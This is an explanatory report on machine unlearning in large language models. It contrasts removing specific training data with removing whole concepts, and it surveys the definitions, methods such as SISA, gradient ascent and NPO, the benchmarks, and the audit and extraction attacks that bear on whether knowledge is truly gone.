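# Data unlearning and concept unlearning in large language models: what each removes and how to tell whether knowledge is gone

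## What it means to ask a language model to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a model lose something it learned in training, without retraining it from scratch. People who ask for unlearning in a large language model usually want one of two things. A woman may discover that a company trained its model on her private emails, and want them removed from the model. A developer may find that a model can give real help to someone making a pathogen, and want a model that knows nothing useful on the subject.

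Both would say that the model should forget, but the woman can identify the text to remove. She has copies of the emails, and the company can search its training data for them. She doesn't mind if the model still writes polite reminders about unpaid invoices much as she did, provided it learned how from other people. The developer has no list of texts to remove. What the model knows about pathogens came from textbooks, journal articles, lecture notes and forum threads, and removing any one of them would change very little. The developer cares only about what somebody can get out of the model afterwards, not where the knowledge came from.

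### What training leaves in a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function containing, typically, billions of adjustable numbers: its parameters, or weights. The function takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, so that the tokens that really do come next in the training text become more probable. The quantity that goes down in the process is the next-token loss. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T and a model with parameters θ, it is

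L(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed.

Developers first train a language model on an enormous general collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples that teach it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of unlearning is also fine-tuning. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) describes the usual procedure as a few more training steps, chosen by rule of thumb, that push the model towards what people think a retrained model would do. The crudest version, gradient ascent, reverses the training process to increase the loss on the text to be forgotten.

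A fact can't simply be deleted from a language model, because training doesn't store it in one place. Each text shifts a great many parameters slightly, and later texts shift the same parameters again. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an operator can find a record and remove it. The same can be done with training data, at least before training starts, but nobody can tell from a trained model's parameters which of them hold a given email. A well-known fact is even harder to remove because it appears in many texts. Liu (2024) gives the example that Biden is the US president, which appears in news articles, books, casual messages and Liu's own blog post. Liu also asks whether unlearning Joe Biden should entail unlearning the colour of Biden's cat, which has no obvious answer.

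The rest of this report relies on the distinction between memorization and generalization. Memorization is the part of a model's success on an example that exists only because that example was in the training data. Researchers can measure it by comparing models trained with and without the example. Suppose one of the woman's emails contains her garage code, which appears nowhere else in the training data. If the model can complete the sentence with the right code, it can do so only because it trained on that email. Generalization is success on one text through patterns learned from others. If the same email opens with an apology for a late reply, the model would complete the apology just as well without having trained on her email, because thousands of other people apologise in the same way. Unlearning the email should therefore remove the model's ability to complete the code but not its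 ability to complete the apology.

### One forget set, two reference models

D is the full set of training data. The forget set, S, is the set of examples that someone gives an unlearning method to specify what it should remove. The retain set is the data whose effect on the model should stay. In the simplest case, it is D without S.

What should the model look like once the method has done its work? Researchers usually answer by pointing to another model, one that somebody could in principle train from scratch on different data. The difficulty is that there are two candidates for this retrained reference. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a paper of April 2026, set them side by side:

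- a model trained on D without S, that is, without the particular examples in the forget set;
- a model trained on D without S-full, where S-full contains every example in D of the concept or behaviour that S represents.

In both cases, the unlearned model should be statistically indistinguishable from the reference model, and the cases differ only in which data the reference model was trained without. Researchers have defined this condition precisely using the mathematics of privacy.

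The same paper has a drawing that shows how much this matters. In it, the training set consists of circles, stars and other shapes, and the original model classifies all of them correctly. The forget set contains two circles and one star.

A model retrained without those three examples still gets the two missing circles right, because it learned about circles from the many others in the data. It gets the missing star wrong, because stars are scarcer and the remaining data did not teach it enough to recognise this one. So a method that aims to match the retrained model should leave the original model's answers on the two circles unchanged, even though both are in the forget set.

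We can also treat the same forget set S, two circles and a star, as a sample of the behaviour "being a circle or a star", and retrain without S-full, which contains every circle and star. This model fails on all circles and stars, including the many that nobody listed, but still classifies the other shapes correctly. The right outcome of unlearning is therefore one new mistake if the standard is the model retrained without S, but failure on every circle and star if the standard is the model retrained without S-full.

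The drawing is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes, as Triantafillou and colleagues state, that retraining without circles and stars harms performance only on those shapes. Real subjects overlap more. A model trained on ovals but never on circles might still do fairly well on circles, and might do worse on ovals than if it had also seen circles. Still, the drawing shows that the unlearned model should get an example right if the retrained model does. This contradicts the common intuition that a model has forgotten an example when it starts to get it wrong.

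The effect of removing specified examples depends on what they contributed to the model. If other data would have taught the model the same things, almost nothing should change. If the model had memorized the examples and learned little else from them, it should lose only those examples. But the examples may also have taught it something general. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by a rival's system, and the model gets better at mathematics as a result. Making the model refuse to repeat those solutions does not by itself remove their influence. If a model trained without them is worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model must be too, even though the company would rather keep the improvement.

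The woman's emails fit the first reference well. S is the set of emails, and the company should aim for the model it would have had without them. But her colleagues may have quoted the emails in replies that S does not include. Liu makes the same point about the *New York Times*, which can list its articles but not every quotation or paraphrase of them. A model trained without the listed texts may still reproduce the quoted passages, which the first reference allows. If S contains every relevant example, it is the same set as S-full, and the two references coincide.

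The developer needs the reference model trained without S-full, which is much harder to define. A few papers on pathogens could stand for more than one larger set, just as two circles and a star could be examples of "circles and stars" or of "shapes with a regular outline". Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that forgets bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or the broadly relevant chemistry as well. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to specify S-full. They also exclude very general capabilities from their definition, such as edge detection in images, which may arise from so many different training examples that no particular subset is the natural one to leave out. Researchers who work on a model that somebody else pretrained often do not know what was in the training data D, so the examples in their forget set may never have been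 part of it. For a large model already in use, the reference without S-full is therefore usually a thought experiment that clearly describes what the developer wants but provides no model to compare against.

### How the word came to cover both

Bogen and colleagues trace the idea of removing an example from a trained model to work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, more than two decades ago, on "decremental learning" in support vector machines, a type of classifier. The name "machine unlearning" came later, in 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* proposed systems that could remove a piece of data and undo its effects on everything computed from it, so that they would run "as if the data had never existed".

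The simplest way to make a model forget data is to delete the data and retrain, but this can be slow. One malware detector in Cao and Yang's experiments took over a day to retrain after a single bad sample. They instead rewrote the learning algorithm so that it depended on the data only through a small number of sums. They could then remove a sample by subtracting its contribution from each sum and recomputing the model, which took less than a second for the same detector. No comparable shortcut is available for modern language models, because their training does not reduce to a few sums.

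Most histories of unlearning start with privacy, and privacy law did encourage the research. Cao and Yang cite the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), then gave people the right to have organisations erase their personal data "without undue delay". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists the exceptions, which include freedom of expression and public health. Lawyers still disagree about whether the right applies to trained models, but researchers set out to meet it. cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post by the team behind one of the best-known early methods, opens with the question of what an organisation should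 do with its models when users ask it to delete their data.

Besides protecting privacy, Cao and Yang wanted unlearning to help security systems recover after an attacker had planted false training data, and to help recommendation systems recover from noise. For example, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show kept arriving on his phone even after he deleted the search. In these cases, as with the woman's emails, somebody can identify the records, so early research concentrated on exact unlearning, which guarantees the same result as retraining without the forget set. According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), those methods generally break down at the scale of today's models.

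The targets of unlearning changed when researchers began applying it to language models. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers had tried to make these models unlearn, and its entries for 2022 already include toxic language as well as private information. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to stop a model from producing Harry Potter content, whether it had learned that content from the books, blog posts or news articles. Their target was a concept, which a list of training documents could not express. WMDP, released in 2024, is a set of multiple-choice questions used to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security before and after unlearning. Liu and colleagues therefore defined unlearning for language models as eliminating both the influence of a target and the "associated model capabilities".

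In May 2024, Liu divided the motives for unlearning into access revocation, where someone takes back data that the developer had no right to keep, and model correction, where the developer wants to fix something undesirable in the model. He thought that correction could do without formal guarantees, because developers are willing to release models they judge safe enough, but that revocation might require proof.

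### The dispute over names

"Unlearning" now refers to two different tasks, and in 2026 two groups of researchers tried to resolve the ambiguity. Triantafillou and colleagues start from statistical learning theory, where training means reducing a model's error on a finite set of examples and learning means reducing its error on the whole population the examples come from. By analogy, they call removing particular examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the concept behind them.

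Yoon and colleagues propose the opposite usage. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, and would call the rest by other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment. "Unlearning" therefore refers to the developer's request in one paper and the woman's request in the other.

Triantafillou and colleagues consider simply using the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but object that they blur mechanism and outcome. Every method at issue takes data as its input, so in a sense all of them are data unlearning. The result of applying a method to a forget set can range from no change to the loss of a whole subject. If a model loses a whole subject after a method is applied to three documents, it is unclear whether to call this data unlearning, because the input was documents, or concept unlearning, because the model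 lost a subject.

They argue that the field needs a common vocabulary, and that it isn't enough for each paper to state the setting it studies, because the confusion has already caused problems. They grant that coordinating definitions across so large a literature would be a big undertaking. They give a good example from Goel and colleagues (2024), who studied the removal of corrupted training data. Existing algorithms were built for the case where the forget set holds all of the corrupted examples, and they failed catastrophically when it held only some. They failed because the second task is concept unlearning, with the corruption as the concept, and nobody had designed them for that. The same confusion can lead researchers to choose the wrong test. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data, is a reasonable way to check whether the woman's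 emails are gone, but a poor way to check the pathogen model, because that model could pass the test on every paper in the forget set and still have learned the subject from papers outside it.

These examples show that a target has to be stated, but not that stating it requires new terms. A paper that specifies which retrained model the result should match has answered the objection about mechanism and outcome, whatever it calls the task. Yoon and colleagues accept qualified terms as "a reasonable compromise" if each one comes with an explicit guarantee and baseline. From here on, *data unlearning* means removing the effect that specified training examples had on a model. Its reference is the model trained on D without S. *Concept unlearning* means removing a concept, body of knowledge or capability, including what the model learned from examples nobody listed. Its reference, where one can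 be defined, is the model trained on D without S-full. Both terms describe the goal of the request, not the algorithm's input or what it achieves.

### Suppression, and four views of success

The company and the developer could also respond to these requests without removing anything from the model. *Suppression* means making a model or system less likely to output something that the model's parameters may still encode. The company could filter out any text resembling the woman's emails before it reaches users. The developer could fine-tune the model to decline questions about pathogens. Bogen and colleagues count both measures as suppression, although fine-tuning changes the model and filtering changes only the system around it. They note that researchers now commonly class such measures as unlearning, even though the measures arguably have nothing to do with unlearning anything.

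*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Michigan State University and IBM, sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers intended to remove knowledge or to suppress it. It also discusses findings that many methods designed for removal may in practice work by suppression, which is why the definition says "may still encode". An ordinary conversation will not distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has the fact but almost never produces it, because both can give the same answer to the same question.

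Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as forgetting, and most hold some version of four views. The strictest view is that the model should match one that never trained on the data. Researchers who worry about dangerous capabilities tend to say that the model should lose the concept, regardless of which data it learned the concept from. Bogen and colleagues, and others concerned with law and policy, hold that what counts as forgetting depends on the purpose of the request, and that controlling the outputs may be enough for some purposes. Finally, some researchers doubt that anyone can reliably remove knowledge from a trained model, and conclude that developers have to keep it out, or keep it separable, during training.

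## The view that the model should match one never trained on the data

The woman objects that the company trained on her emails at all, so the obvious remedy is the model it would have produced without them. Researchers who take the strictest view of unlearning judge success against that model.

A strong argument for this standard is that the company only has to identify which texts are hers, without interpreting them. If it promised instead to remove "what the model knows about her", somebody would have to decide whether that included her job title, which is also on her employer's website, or her habit of ending emails with a joke. With the retrained reference, nobody has to make these decisions. A model trained without her emails would still learn her job title from the website but would have no way to learn the garage code, so the job title stays and the code is removed.

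The reference also determines what the model should keep. A model that has lost the garage code but can no longer write a reminder about an unpaid invoice doesn't match the retrained model, so damage counts as failure just as leftover memory does. The standard also covers effects that nobody thought to look for. If training on the emails made the model a little better at guessing who her doctor is, a model that matches the reference has lost that improvement too. The standard doesn't guarantee that the model will never produce her words, because a model can sometimes complete text that it never saw.

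### The definition

Two training runs on the same data don't produce the same model, because developers start each run from random parameters and feed in the data in random order. It would therefore make no sense to require an unlearned model to equal the retrained model number for number, when two retrained models wouldn't equal each other. The requirement has to concern the whole spread of models that each procedure might produce. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues proposed comparing the two spreads with a measure adapted from differential privacy, the mathematics of limiting how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's record. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, extended the definition to long sequences of requests. Triantafillou and colleagues write it for a single request. An unlearning algorithm U is (ε, δ)-unlearning for a training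 algorithm A if, for every dataset D, every forget set S and every set R of possible models,

P[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

P[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

A(D) is the original model, trained on the data D, and A(D∖S) is a model trained on D without the forget set S. U takes the original model, S and D, and returns the unlearned model. P is probability over all the random choices in training and unlearning. R can be any set of models, such as all those that complete the garage code correctly. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models fall in R, and delta (δ) allows a small additional difference. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have identical distributions, which is exact unlearning.

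There are two inequalities because the models can differ in either direction. The first rules out an unlearned model that completes the garage code much more often than a retrained model would. The second rules out one that fails at something a retrained model would do well, such as completing the apology for a late reply.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. If the garage code has four digits and a retrained model would guess it once in 10,000 attempts, the unlearned model can get it right at most about 1.105 times in 10,000. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to show you a retrained model or an unlearned one, no test can tell you which it is more than about 52.5% of the time.

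To protect a secret, δ has to be much smaller than the chance of guessing it. With δ = 0.01, the unlearned model could complete the code about 101 times in 10,000, compared with about once by guessing, and still satisfy the definition.

R can be any set, so the bound holds for every possible test of the finished model, which no list of questions can guarantee. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026. They define exact unlearning as equality of the two distributions, "not agreement on a finite prompt set".

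The definition leaves open which model it applies to. Neel and colleagues distinguish between the model that a company publishes and the internal state that it saves for handling the next deletion request. They call an algorithm "perfect" if the saved state also meets the definition. Otherwise, the company could publish a model that meets the bound while keeping a saved state that still contains traces of the emails. They accept that this requires extra trust in the company's security.

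### Retraining, whole and in shards

Retraining from scratch on D∖S meets the definition with ε = δ = 0, and this needs no testing because, as Liu puts it, "the algorithm is the proof". But retraining a large model for each person who asks is expensive. Liu suggests that a provider could collect requests and satisfy them all at its next scheduled retraining, since many providers already retrain regularly. Whether the woman should have to wait that long is a legal question.

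In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) reduced the computation needed for retraining by preparing for deletion requests in advance. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between models. Each model then classifies new inputs, and the majority prediction is used. When somebody asks for an example to be deleted, the company removes it from the one shard that contains it and retrains only that shard's model, since the others weren't trained on the example.

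With 20 shards, one deletion therefore means retraining on 5% of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Suppose 20 requests arrive together, each for a random example. The probability that a given shard doesn't contain a particular one of these examples is 0.95, so the probability that it contains none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.36), or about 13, which is 64% of the data. With 60 requests, it is about 19. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA saves time only while the number of requests in a batch is less than about three times the number of shards.

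The developer also saves a copy of each model at intervals during its training. Each shard is divided into slices, and the model is trained on them one after another. If the unwanted example is in a late slice, the developer can restart training from the copy saved just before that slice. For a single random request, the expected speed-up is at most 1.5 times. Saving copies takes more storage but doesn't reduce accuracy, as long as the developer adjusts the length of training.

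Sharding lowers accuracy because each model learns from much less data. Using 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned 8 examples from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by retraining, and 18 examples from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task with a thousand image categories, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and the accuracy of the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points.

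Bourtoule and colleagues respond to the worry about too many requests by estimating, from requests to Google, that people ask for the deletion of only about one item in a million. But SISA's limit depends on the number of requests, not on their share of the data. At that rate, ImageNet's 1.28 million images would produce about one request, while a billion documents would produce a thousand. If the company handled those thousand in one batch, it would have to retrain all 20 shards. The random split would also scatter the woman's emails across nearly all the shards, so the company would do better to keep each person's data in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues consider something similar, grouping the people who are most likely to ask for deletion, but they warn that this may make the model less fair to those groups.

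Liu thinks the evidence on scaling is against training a large language model on separate shards of data, since large models get better by training on more data together. He wonders, though, whether recent techniques for merging separately trained models might revive the idea. A compromise is to shard only the last stage of training. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model trained on all of ImageNet and divided only a second, smaller dataset into ten shards, which reduced the loss in top-1 accuracy to about four points. A language model's developer could do the same with fine-tuning data, but this wouldn't help the woman if her emails were in the pretraining data.

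SISA's guarantee also depends on how people choose what to delete. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the method is exact when deletion requests don't depend on the models the company has published. In practice they may well depend on them, since people might ask for deletion because they found that the model recites their messages. The paper extends the guarantee to such cases by drawing the shards independently, so that an example can fall into more than one.

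### Certified removal and why its proofs stop at simple models

If exact unlearning takes too much computation, a company could accept a small ε and δ and adjust the existing model instead. Researchers call this certified removal when it comes with a proof. Neel and colleagues train the existing model for a few more steps on the remaining data, then add random noise to its parameters. Guo and colleagues take a single larger step that also uses the curvature of the loss.

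The proofs work because the models are simple. For a method such as logistic regression with the usual penalty on large parameters, the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point that training always approaches. Deleting one example moves that point by only a small distance, which can be bounded in advance. A few steps of further training bring the old model close to the new lowest point. The remaining distance is also bounded, so the company can calculate how much noise will hide it. Anyone who examines the result can barely tell whether the company started from the old model or from scratch.

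A large language model's loss has many low regions rather than one, and where a training run ends up depends on its starting point and the order of the data. If the company retrained without one email, the run might end somewhere quite different. Without a bound on that distance, nobody can say how much noise would be enough to hide the difference, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. For more complicated models, Guo and colleagues had to rely on features learned either from public data or by a differentially private process. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, Guo and colleagues gave no guarantee for the public data.

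Some researchers have since tried to extend the proofs. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites three papers from 2025 on certified unlearning for neural networks or for losses that aren't bowl-shaped, so some certificates now cover more than simple models. Most of the difficulties Liu raised in 2024 concern scale. Methods based on differential privacy process each training example separately, which takes too much memory in a large model. Their guarantees can also weaken as requests accumulate, because ε grows at best with the square root of the number of requests. At that rate, an ε of 0.1 after one request would be about 1 after a hundred, and at ε = 1 an outcome can be about 2.7 times as likely as after retraining. Liu also asks who should decide which values of ε and δ are good enough, which the definition doesn't specify.

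### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Most unlearning of language models therefore comes with no proof, only fine-tuning followed by tests. The method that Jang and colleagues applied to language models is gradient ascent. For a text x in the forget set, it minimises

L_GA(θ) = log P_θ(x) = Σₜ log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the next-token loss with its sign reversed, and in practice the developer averages it over the forget set.

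This loss has no lowest value. As the probability of the text approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training can always lower the loss further. The gradient doesn't shrink either. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the token to be forgotten has probability p, gradient ascent pushes its score down in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 0.999 at p = 0.001. The method therefore pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped producing. Because the model uses the same parameters for all other text, it soon loses the ability to write coherently.

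Even before this happens, gradient ascent moves the model away from the retrained reference. A model trained without the woman's emails would still assign a very high probability to the apology for a late reply and a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the right garage code, but gradient ascent drives both probabilities towards zero.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, slows the process down. Its loss for a text x is

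L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · log(1 + (P_θ(x) / P_ref(x))^β)

P_ref is the model before unlearning, kept frozen for comparison, and β is a positive number chosen by the developer. As the probability of the text falls towards zero, the ratio, r, falls too, and the loss approaches zero, its lower limit. The gradient of NPO is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the two methods have the same gradient. With β = 1, once the text has become a hundred times less probable, the factor is about 0.02, so training barely lowers the probability any further.

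*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) agrees that NPO and its relatives collapse more gracefully than gradient ascent, but objects that they "tend to saturate without converging to a well-defined target". On the strictest view, the lack of such a target is the main weakness of both methods, because neither loss contains any information about what a model trained without the forget set would do. NPO slows down as the model moves further from its starting point, and it would stop where a retrained model would be only by luck. Many developers add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. This term protects the rest of the model but doesn't specify how probable the garage code should be.

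### Measuring the distance to the retrained model

These methods come with no proof that they work, so their results have to be measured. The most direct approach is to produce many unlearned models and many retrained ones and compare them. In the NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge, which Liu describes, each entry had to produce 512 unlearned models, and the organisers compared them with 512 models retrained without the forget set. For each example they estimated an ε from how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart, then combined the estimates into a score on which higher was better. Retrained models scored about 0.19. The winning entry scored about 0.12, nearly two-thirds as much, and gradient ascent scored about 0.06. The challenge used small networks that classified photographs of faces, and retraining a large language model 512 times would be impractical.

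Membership inference is a test that takes less compute. A simple version measures the model's loss on an email and classifies the email as training data if the loss is unusually low. To test unlearning, an evaluator runs the same attack on the unlearned model and on a retrained one and checks that it is equally accurate on both. The comparison can reveal two failures. If the loss on the woman's emails is still low, the model retains information from them. If it is far higher than on other people's unseen emails, as it may be after gradient ascent, an attacker can use the high loss to identify hers.

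Averages can make this test misleading. Suppose a company has unlearned 100 emails, and an attacker does no better than chance on 99 of them but is always right about the one with the garage code. The attacker's average success is 50.5%, which looks almost perfect, but the company has failed on the email that mattered most. Hayes and colleagues found a similar problem with real methods in 2024. The usual tests apply the same attack to every example, and attacks tailored to each example showed that these tests overstated the privacy unlearning gave. Some methods also made some examples safer and others more exposed.

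TOFU (Maini et al., 2024), the best-known unlearning benchmark for language models, uses invented data so that evaluators can build the retrained reference without repeating pretraining. It consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so no model can have learned about them in pretraining. An evaluator fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then applies an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. To build the reference, the evaluator repeats only the fine-tuning, leaving those authors out.

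TOFU then compares the two models using a statistic called forget quality. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator divides the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded correct one, with the probabilities adjusted for answer length. This produces a set of ratios for each model, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A value close to zero means the unlearned model clearly differs from the retrained one.

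A high value is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1% split contains only two authors, and with so few questions the test can easily miss a real difference. The statistic also pools all the questions, so if the unlearned model retained knowledge of one author and forgot another too thoroughly, the two errors could cancel out and the collections would still match. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model also does not show the spread of models that the formal definition is about.

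MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, evaluates unlearning on real text from the *Harry Potter* books and BBC news articles, using six criteria. The model should not reproduce the forgotten text word for word or answer questions about its content, and membership inference should not reveal that the model was trained on it. The model should still perform well on the retain set. The method should also keep working when the forget set gets larger and when several requests arrive one after another. The criterion that the model should not answer questions about the text can conflict with the strictest view, which holds that the model should score the same as the retrained model. The retrained model may still answer some questions correctly because other reports of the same events may supply the answers.

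By 2026, researchers could run all of this with OpenUnlearning, an open-source toolkit that combines the standard methods, datasets and tests so that teams can compare methods under the same conditions. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used it to compare their method, BLADE, with seven others. BLADE alternates between repairing the model on the retain set and making it uncertain about the forget set, and it stops increasing the uncertainty on a token once the model is uncertain enough. On MUSE's news articles, BLADE remained stable through four successive unlearning requests, while the strongest competitor collapsed.

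Their results on TOFU also show how far the measurements have moved from using the retrained model as the reference. Their score combines general usefulness, a low probability for the correct answers about forgotten authors, and little overlap in wording with those answers. With 1% of the authors to forget, BLADE scored at least 0.800, while the model retrained without those authors scored 0.655. The retrained model lost points mainly because its answers still shared a good deal of wording with the correct ones, as one might expect of a model that has learned how biographies are usually written.

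Toufikuzzaman and colleagues describe the retrained model as an upper bound, but a method can easily beat it on this score by leaving a model with less knowledge than one never trained on the data. That may be fine for someone who wants the information gone, but if the goal is to undo the effect of training, a score of 0.8 misses the target as much as 0.5 does. Reporting each quantity next to the retrained model's would make this obvious. Xu and colleagues also prefer to report the different kinds of evidence separately rather than combine them into one score.

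### The objection that weights cannot prove deletion

Suppose the company gives the woman's lawyer the parameters of its new model and says that her emails are gone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an expert could not confirm this by examining the parameters, even in principle, because different datasets can produce the same model.

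Liu gives the simplest example, a straight line fitted through points that all lie exactly on it. Removing one point leaves the line unchanged, so nobody could tell from the line whether that point had been in the data. In a neural network, each training step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples. Thudi and colleagues show that it is often possible to find another batch, without the unwanted example, whose average gradient is almost identical. They call this forging. Without deleting anything, a dishonest company could replace every batch in its training records that contained one of the woman's emails with a forged one, then present the altered records as evidence that the existing model had never trained on her emails. Checking even a complete log of the training run would not reveal the forgery, because each step would be correct to within normal rounding error.

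"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning should not be defined by a model's final parameters. It argues that a company can claim only that it followed a procedure that removes the effect of the data, and that someone outside the company must be able to check that it did.

The forging argument refutes the idea that a model has unlearned something if its parameters could have been reached without the data. The (ε, δ) definition requires more, because it compares how likely two procedures are to produce each possible model. A forger who leaves the old model unchanged hasn't shown that honest retraining would be likely to produce it. The definition therefore already applies to procedures, as Thudi and colleagues say it should.

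The practical half of the objection still holds. Bourtoule and colleagues assume in their problem setup that the company is honest, and people can take reassurance from "the algorithm is the proof" only if they know the company ran the algorithm. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques that let one party prove to another that it ran a particular program. Until such techniques work for large models, the woman has to rely on an auditor who can inspect the company's training process.

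### The objection from people who kept the old model

The other objection applies even when the company is honest and retrains perfectly. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, consider an attacker who has the models from before and after the deletion. This is realistic when developers release models for anyone to download, since people keep old copies. The only systematic difference between the two models is that one trained on the deleted text, so comparing them points the attacker towards that text.

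The attack generates text one token at a time. It favours tokens to which the old model assigns a higher probability than the new one does, exaggerating the difference, and ignores tokens that are very unlikely under the old model. The experiments used two fairly small models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. Each model was fine-tuned on a dataset, and exact unlearning then meant repeating the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. In the MUSE experiment, the attacker was given the first half of each deleted sentence, and the measure was how often it recovered the second half exactly.

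| What the attacker has | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| New model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Old model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

They also made up medical notes and gave the attacker a few facts about each patient, such as a name and date of birth. The exact-match rate was 0% with the new model alone, 14% with the old model alone, and 21% with both.

Defenders of the retrained reference can reply that exact unlearning did what it was supposed to do. Someone who has only the new model recovers almost nothing. Neel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the definition compares one finished model with another and does not cover an observer who sees the model both before and after a deletion. They cited Chen and colleagues, who had already used such a pair of models for membership inference against SISA. Wu and colleagues add that an attacker can recover the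 text itself from a language model, not just learn that it was in the training data.

Much of the leak also comes from the old model, which the attacker would still have if the company had refused the deletion request. Deletion raised the rate of exact recovery by only about five percentage points for Llama-2-7B, but it more than doubled the rate for Phi-1.5, exposing more text from people who had asked for deletion to be safer. The increase was largest when the old model had memorized the data only moderately, which Wu and colleagues consider usual for a well-trained model.

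The researchers tested two defences against the attack. The first mixed unrelated text into the retraining data so that comparing the old and retrained models would reveal less. Even ten times as much unrelated text as deleted text weakened the attack only slightly. The second added noise to every training step. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to roughly what an attacker could extract from the old model alone, but the retrained model was then barely better on the retain set than before any fine-tuning.

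Neel and colleagues' method protects against an observer with both models by adding fresh noise at every deletion. Its guarantee for the pair is (2ε, 2δ), so with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, an attacker trying to tell whether a given example was in the data would be right at most 55% of the time. But its proof needs a bowl-shaped loss. A company that serves its model only through its own website can withdraw the old version and stop publishing token probabilities, although an attacker may already have saved some. Once a company has released the parameters, it can't recall them, and each later deletion gives anyone with an old copy something new to compare it with.

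## The view that the model should lose the concept, whatever data taught it

Even if a developer could prove that a thousand papers on pathogens no longer influence a model, the model could still know the same material from other documents. Researchers who work on dangerous capabilities therefore judge unlearning by what the model still knows. They want a method that uses some examples of a subject to remove the model's knowledge of the whole subject.

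*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes the task as unlearning a whole distribution of hazardous knowledge from limited samples. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) makes a similar case for people and events. Someone may want a model to forget everything about her or an incident she was involved in, but the company usually can't tell which documents taught the model those things, and often it no longer has access to the original training data.

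Triantafillou and colleagues use differential privacy as an extreme example to separate data unlearning from concept unlearning. Differentially private training ensures that no single document has more than a slight effect on the model. Data unlearning of one document then requires no change, because there is almost nothing to undo. But the model may have learned the subject well from all the documents together, and making it lose the subject would take a large change.

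Methods designed for listed texts can also fail to remove the concept. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which gradient ascent and NPO stopped a model from producing the target text, but the model still produced paraphrases containing the same information. Lowering the probability of one sentence raises the probability of others, and the most likely alternatives often mean the same thing.

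### A definition without a model to compare against

On this view, the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained without S-full, even though the method receives only S. Triantafillou and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure indistinguishability. One could use the (ε, δ) bound, or perhaps another measure of distance between distributions.

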